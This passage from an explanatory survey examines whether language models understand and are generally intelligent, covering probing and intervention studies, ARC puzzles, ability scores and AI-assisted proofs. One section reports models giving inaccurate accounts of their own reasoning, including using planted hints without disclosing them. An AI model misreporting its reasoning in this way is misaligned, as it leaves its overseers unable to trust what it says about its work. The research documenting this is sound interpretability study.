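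Orr and colleagues add that Centaur does not specify how long any mental step takes. It therefore could not explain why people in Shepard and Metzler's experiment needed an extra second for every 60 degrees of rotation. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because many of the original experiments used pictures or timed displays, while Centaur received written versions that nobody has given to people.

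Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether fitting human choices well requires anything special about Centaur. They used a task in which a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Psychologists use it to distinguish people who plan using what they know about where each ship tends to go from people who repeat whichever choice brought treasure last time. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about the task's structure but did not train them on the task. In some comparisons, these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, with no statistically significant difference.

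The "ascription fallacy" is crediting a system with a human mental process because its output matches a person's. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying an aeroplane's engines won't explain how a bird flies. One experiment shows that several differently trained systems can reach a similar fit to human behaviour, so the fit can't show whether Centaur uses the human method or a different one.

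Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and suggest using it to improve existing theories. This more modest aim seems reasonable. If Centaur predicts choices that a psychologist's theory gets wrong, those choices contain a pattern that the theory has missed and that the psychologist still has to explain.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

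To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They often train a small program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the activations alone. Researchers have used probes to recover the approximate locations of cities and the dates of historical events from a version of Llama. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. A powerful probe may also do some of the computation needed to work out the fact, which makes the network seem to have computed more than it did.

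Researchers can test whether part of a network helps produce an answer by changing some of the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. The same approach would work on an adding machine with a small wheel that moves whenever a sum requires carrying. The wheel might do the carrying, or it might just be attached to the part that does. To find out, someone could turn the wheel by hand during a sum that needs no carrying. If the answer came out ten too high, the wheel would be part of the method.

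The classic example involves Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network in 2023 to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a board, but their probes could still recover the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position, not in the real one. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which others would not be expected to change its predictions in this way.

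These probes were complex enough to leave some doubt about whether the network represented the board or the probes computed it. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of that doubt by recovering the board with a far simpler probe. The simpler probe worked only when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A researcher who looked only for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board in any simple way.

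A network can also predict well with a poor picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan until they could predict the next turn almost perfectly. The models' performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unusual but legal detours, and the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The training data made a difference in Othello too. A model trained on random games passed the group's tests for a consistent picture of the game, but one trained on championship games did not. Random games reach many positions that sensible players avoid, so a model trained on them is more likely to learn the whole game.

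Researchers have also used interventions to study theory of mind in models. Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two small language models stories about characters with false beliefs. Their probes could recover what the character believed separately from what was true. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found altered the models' answers, even in tasks that had not been used to train the probes. Bortoletto and colleagues found that changes of wording that should not have mattered easily disturbed the models' representations of a character's belief, while their representations of the true situation were fairly stable. This fragility may help explain why earlier models could pass a standard story but fail a slightly altered one.

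### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, added 36 and 59. Its method was unlike that of either adding machine. Some parts of the network estimated the size of the answer. At the same time, others used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they produced 95.

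The model's answer was correct, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described a method it had not used, the one taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, separately from learning how to add.

The model's mistakes might not have revealed its method either. If its estimate of the size were slightly too low, the answer would have the right final digit but be ten too low, as happens when someone forgets to carry. An examiner would need to notice that the model's answers were sometimes ten too high as well. Testing the model on enough well-chosen sums could probably have exposed the difference, but it would have helped to know what to look for.

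The model's method is more flexible than a table of complete sums. The component that handled numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number, with no written sum. But the method isn't one general procedure like carrying. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a separate study of arithmetic that found a "bag of heuristics", many small parts that each handled a narrow pattern of numbers. A system like this may get many new sums right but fail on those that its patterns don't cover.

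Models can give misleading accounts of their reasoning in other tasks too. When experimenters arranged a set of examples so that the correct option always came first, models tended to choose the first option but gave other reasons for their answers. In another study, models used hints that researchers had planted in the questions, but their written reasoning usually did not disclose this. People also misreport their reasons. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

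These reports are sometimes informative. In another 2025 study, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for text in capital letters into a model while it was handling an ordinary request. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model sometimes mentioned something loud or intense. On those occasions, at least, its report depended on its internal state. Mitchell's group was uncertain whether models had actually used the rules they stated for the ConceptARC puzzles.

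Interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, still covers only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method for tracing computations gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* surveyed the evidence on language, knowledge of the world, theory of mind, self-knowledge and consciousness, and found that most of it was behavioural in every area. Because interventions require access to a model's internal numbers, they were mostly limited to small models and narrow tasks. Researchers had hardly begun to use them on models that act over many steps. Developers can study their own leading models, but outsiders find it hard to repeat the work.

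In one of the 2026 studies in that survey, Gurnee and colleagues removed activity from what they call a model's J-space and argued from the effects that the model uses this space in higher-order tasks. Experiments that remove something need careful interpretation. Taking out a radio's fuse silences it, but the fuse doesn't determine what the radio plays. An intervention that changes an answer in one specific, predicted way, as in the Othello experiment, is better evidence of what a part does than one that only makes performance worse.

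### What would a mechanism prove?

Suppose that researchers had traced every step by which a model reached an answer. Philosophers would still disagree about whether they had found understanding. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to connect the two questions by distinguishing three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation:

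1. In conceptual understanding, the model has an internal feature that brings together the different ways in which the same thing can appear.
2. In understanding the state of the world, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
3. In principled understanding, it stops relying on separately memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them.

The network that keeps track of an Othello board is a good example of the second kind. The machine that adds by carrying is an example of the third, which the table machine lacks. Beckmann and Queloz point out that language models often use several different mechanisms at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added numbers. One model can therefore have a general method for part of a task and memorised patterns for the rest, and a single verdict on whether it understands would hide this.

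The most convincing reason to count a compact procedure as better understanding than a large table is that the procedure works in cases nobody has tested. Someone who knows that a machine adds by carrying can expect it to add twelve-digit numbers correctly, even if it has been tested only on two-digit ones. On this reasoning, evidence about the mechanism is useful in much the same way as evidence from altered tests, because both help to predict what the system will do next.

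Other philosophers think behaviour can justify attributing beliefs and understanding to a system without knowing its mechanism. Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, even if we know nothing about its code. The mechanism explains why such predictions succeed, but on Dennett's view we don't need to find a separate object inside the system that is the belief.

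In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply a bolder version of this approach to language models. They start with plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, and that knowing something involves believing it. They conclude that such models understand and have beliefs and intentions, but leave aside whether they are conscious. They reject arguments of the form "it is just predicting the next word", because a description of a person's neurons would also leave out everything we recognise as thought.

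They are right that a low-level description doesn't by itself rule out understanding, but the plain descriptions they start from can be ambiguous. ELIZA also "asked questions", in the sense that it printed sentences with question marks, and people stopped crediting it with more than that once they knew how it worked. If they were reasonable to do so, then facts about a mechanism can overturn a judgement based on behaviour, which is the claim Block called psychologism.

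The two approaches differ in how they would treat Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds. Cappelen and Dever could say that the model had a mistaken belief about itself, as people often do. Someone who looks first at the mechanism would ask whether the model internally represented its own method or only reproduced a familiar explanation. If it only reproduced one, calling that explanation the model's belief about itself would suggest a connection to the addition that the researchers did not find.

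Searle would have accepted neither approach, because he thought no computation was enough for understanding. A complete diagram of a network's method would be just another program for the man in the Chinese Room to follow. In 1990 he also argued that computation is not a physical property of a machine. He claimed that an observer with enough ingenuity could describe the movements of molecules in a wall as running a word processor. If he was right, the Othello board might exist only in the researchers' description of the network.

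The interventions answer that later argument well. Li and colleagues changed the activations for part of the board and predicted which moves would become legal. Nobody could pick a letter in the wall's imaginary document, move the corresponding molecules and correctly predict how the rest of the document would change. The organisation the researchers found is therefore in the network, however people describe it. But Searle denied that even a simulated brain would understand, so a much simpler structure in a language model would not have persuaded him.

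## Is success across many fields enough to count as general intelligence?

The network that learned to track an Othello board can do nothing else, so nobody would call it generally intelligent. A current language model can write software, explain a contract and solve an olympiad problem, and some philosophers think this breadth is enough for general intelligence. Others think it shows only that developers have trained one system on nearly everything. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Researchers have tried measuring how efficiently a system learns, how many human abilities it has, and whether models that do well on one test also do well on the rest.

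### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high level of skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce it by building their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving the program a vast amount of practice. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

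Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Priors are the useful information the system had before starting the task, and experience is the useful new information it received while learning. Both are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and the simplest program that handles the practice examples. If the test cases are just like the practice examples, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the average,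 however well the system does.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5, starting with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. An examiner would give them the same mark, but on Chollet's definition the first is twice as intelligent.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests. He compares machines with people on human tasks, and recommends doing so only when both start with similar knowledge, but he doesn't assume that an intelligent machine must work like a brain. He also denies that human intelligence is universal. People are good at finding the shortest route round a small number of points, for example, but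 they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to put this definition into practice. In one of them, three examples each show a grid with an unfinished symmetrical pattern, followed by the completed version. The solver has to work out from these that the puzzle is about symmetry, then complete a new pattern with every square correct. ARC assumes only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

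Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that now runs the tests, describes a set of small video games with no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number taken by people who are also new to the game.

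| Version | What the solver faces | Early best score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles that take people about 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | Near the maximum (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles that take people about five minutes | 3% (May 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% with standard software, 100% with added software (December 2026) |

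The 3 per cent figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first version as nearly saturated. Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles, Claude Fable 5.2 led ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, and GPT-6.2 Astra got the perfect score.

Scores on the grid puzzles have risen for reasons that Chollet's formula would partly discount. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successes, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green while solving a puzzle, although the prompt contained no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. Chollet's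 formula counts such practice as prior knowledge, so practice can raise a model's score without raising its intelligence. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small is very unlikely to have broad abilities, so solving the puzzles evidently takes less general intelligence than their designer hoped. Chollet had warned in 2019 that unintelligent shortcuts might exist.

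The games are harder to prepare for, because the designers checked that a solution to one would not be much help with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules quickly. But the score counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning between moves or the enormous amount of training beforehand, so it doesn't show that the model learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense.

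The software around a model also has a large effect on its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems fair, since human players remember theirs. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does more, by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. That procedure supplies part of the method the player was supposed to find, so some of the credit belongs to its designers.

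### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and level of ability of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth ten points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

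| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory fixes the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success by choosing the ones a machine happens to have. But people still had to decide how to adapt the tests and how much each ability should count. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a machine could earn nine points for speed even if it could not remember anything new from one session to the next.

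Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, the scores should not be added. Multiplying them would give both models zero, including the one that totals 57 per cent, because neither could store long-term memories. That seems too harsh, since a person with severe amnesia can still reason well about a new problem. Philosophers and others in this debate have no agreed way to choose between the two methods.

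Using a theory of human abilities also assumes that a machine's abilities divide up as ours do. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. A model might, for example, keep written notes and reread them instead of storing a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are inefficient and break down on work that lasts for days or weeks. People keep diaries too, so relying on notes shouldn't by itself count against a model. The claim that the workaround breaks down is a stronger objection, and researchers can test it by giving models longer tasks.

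### A common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, now called *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a similar factor across language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They studied 591 models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the factor they found had an average loading of 0.81. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a score that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.81 corresponds to about two-thirds of the variation.

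Later studies found an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. However, the second study also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of programming and a test of difficult general knowledge, though this figure is uncertain because some of the study's correlations were based on as few as five models.

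A common factor describes how models differ from one another, not what any one model is like inside. Suppose expensive pocket calculators are faster and more accurate than cheap ones at every operation. Their scores would show a strong general factor, but no calculator would be intelligent. Among language models, the factor may mostly reflect how much money and data went into training. Ilić and Gignac themselves ask whether the factor indicates intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has been taught.

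Treating the factor as a machine version of *g* assumes that models' scores are correlated for the same reason as people's. Even in people, a common factor doesn't imply ability at every task. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so fitness is a useful idea, but that doesn't mean a fit person could do every physical task.

### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

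In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They argued that language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's University of California account, for general intelligence they require breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or expertise in everything, since no individual has either, or a humanlike way of thinking, since the human brain may be only one way of being intelligent.

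They sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They said that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third was unnecessary because we don't demand it of people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. In their view, no single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates".

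The argument from success across many fields to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, and its force comes from breadth. A special trick may explain success on any one test, as Deep Blue's search explained its chess. It is much harder to think of a trick that would let one system write working software, solve physics problems and discuss a novel, because a proposed trick has to resemble general intelligence more closely as the tasks become more varied.

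Chen and his co-authors disagree with Chollet about whether intelligence depends on learning quickly. Critics had complained that a language model needs vast amounts of text, whereas a child learns from a few examples. Chen and his co-authors replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet could agree that the two play equally well and still call the faster learner more intelligent. In people, solving hard problems and learning quickly usually go together, so we have never had to distinguish them when we call someone intelligent. A language model can do the first without the second, so two people could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

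### Does it matter that we built them?

Chen and his co-authors compare models with people by what each can do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that the comparison is unequal because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of text. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. To establish that a model has general intelligence, he would want to see behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

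That standard is too strict. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no program could meet it. A brain might fail it too, if neuroscientists traced every thought to the firing of neurons. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learned. Knowing that natural selection produced the human brain doesn't tell us how people do arithmetic. One network trained to predict Othello moves learned to represent the board, which nobody could have inferred from its training task. Bergen similarly says that people have built capable systems without understanding why those systems succeeded.

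The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, the origins of a person or a model are relevant evidence when we judge what lies behind their words. Maudlin is right that considering origins isn't prejudice. But learning about the fakes is a reason to cut the fruit open, not to conclude that it is fake. The equivalent for a language model is to use control experiments and interpretability.

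Maudlin also cites the lookup machine to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. When another commenter pressed him, he added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. That reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

### Does the argument depend on functionalism?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, including how it interacts with other states, rather than by what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that the *Nature* comment assumes functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. His description is closer to behaviourism, since functionalists also care how a system's internal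 states are organised. Most functionalists could agree with Block that the lookup machine has no intelligence.

An inference from behaviour doesn't depend on either doctrine. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever without believing that an infection is a fever. Chen and his colleagues mostly argue in this way, but they sometimes go further, as when they say that a system has a model of the world if it can correctly answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances. This claim equates having such a model with giving the right answers, so Salvaggio's objection does apply to it.

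Salvaggio also objects that developers build language models to produce the signs of thought, so it is circular to use those signs as proof of it. This is a strong objection to relying on fluent or friendly conversation, which models are trained to produce, but a weaker one where success doesn't depend on impressing anyone. He accepts that it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can, because a program either runs or doesn't. The same reasoning applies to mathematical proofs, which can be checked for whether they establish their conclusions.

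### Is general intelligence one thing?

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and objects that asking whether machines have it encourages people to treat it as a single thing. On this view, the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. In the Daily Nous discussion, Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and his co-authors mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussions of AI. Daniel Story notices that they first describe AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later say that controlling a body doesn't count.

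Defenders of the phrase "general intelligence" could reply that many useful words, such as "healthy", cover a mixture of things. Doctors can say that one patient is healthier than another without naming the exact point at which health begins. Chen and his co-authors accept that any threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases such as people and pocket calculators. This is a good defence of the phrase, but clear cases give little guidance on language models, which resemble people in some abilities and calculators in others. Chollet avoids the difficulty by treating general intelligence as a matter of degree that always depends on a chosen range of tasks.

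### Proofs that nobody had written

The *Nature* comment did not rely on the third tier of evidence. AI systems have since settled several famous mathematical problems, three of which are especially useful for testing sceptical explanations.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

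The second result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for *n* choices, so ten more choices multiply the work by about a thousand. Better methods existed, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis even the best possible method would need time that grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, and said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central method with no human input.

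The third is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, working with Claude.

These results rule out the idea that the systems only retrieve stored answers, because no finished proof existed to retrieve. They also rule out the stronger claim that a system trained on human text must fail on any problem that people haven't already solved. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is particularly good evidence against the view that models repeat whatever people usually write, since many papers assumed that the hypothesis was true. The successes also can't be due to gullible judges, as ELIZA's were, because a confident style has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof.

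A sceptic could still say that the systems combine known ideas in new ways and check a very large number of attempts. This may well be part of the explanation, but it also describes much of what mathematicians do. The question is then how well a system chooses which combinations to try. Choosing at random would be hopeless, because the number of possible arguments grows as quickly as the number of possible conversations in Block's table, so the systems must have some way of recognising promising steps. The published proofs don't show how the systems do this, or whether it resembles a mathematician's sense of a problem.

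Success in mathematics could also be narrow. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models do best where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, but historical research and running a school do not. Unlike Deep Blue, the language models that do mathematics can also do many other things, but their proofs can't show how well they do them.

A success is also weaker evidence about a model when a person shared the work. The Riemann proof shows what a mathematician and a model could achieve together, but we can't tell from the result alone how they divided the work. The central method in Anthropic's refutation is clearer evidence about a model, because no person contributed to it. A list of famous successes also leaves out the problems that the same systems tried and failed to solve. FrontierMath partly corrects for this because it has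 a fixed set of questions.

The proofs also leave Searle's argument untouched, since it already assumed perfect answers.

### The same models, different abilities

GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, when OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why it scored so low on the ARC-AGI-3 games. People can solve these games without instructions, but Zeng and colleagues give the model's verified score as 7.78 per cent. Much of the difficulty came from the lost reasoning, but other gaps remain. In Epoch AI's study of its own staff's work, no model met the standard for an employee on any task.

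Models also differ in how often they decline to answer a question they would otherwise get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

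If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of answering wrongly instead of declining would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions. A model with Gemini 4 Argon's rate would give one or two wrong answers and decline the rest, so a person could rely on it much more safely.

Chen and his co-authors replied to complaints about invented facts by pointing out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single error disproves intelligence. But a commenter at Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. A high guessing rate supports this complaint against some models. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4 per cent shows that the complaint doesn't apply to all of them, so learning to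 predict text doesn't inevitably lead to constant guessing.

The rates are also a reason to distrust a single ranking of models by general intelligence. Gemini 4 Argon guessed far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it scored 49.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. A common factor can be a poor guide to choosing between two of the best models even if it explains most of the variation across hundreds of them.

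### When a paper doesn't show that its authors understand it

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has dropped the once common assumption that anyone who writes a correct proof of an important theorem understands it. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are made public with their authors' names. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

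The paper is now weaker evidence that its author understands the proof, because there is another common way to produce such a paper. Maudlin's shopper stopped trusting a glance at the fruit for the same reason. The committee has not decided that the proofs themselves are worse, since a correct proof is just as correct if its author can't follow it.

A video is better evidence of understanding than a paper, but an author could read out an explanation written by a model. Turing's examiner would have interrupted to ask why a particular step was necessary, or what would happen if an assumption were false. A recording can't answer such questions, though both authors and language models can.
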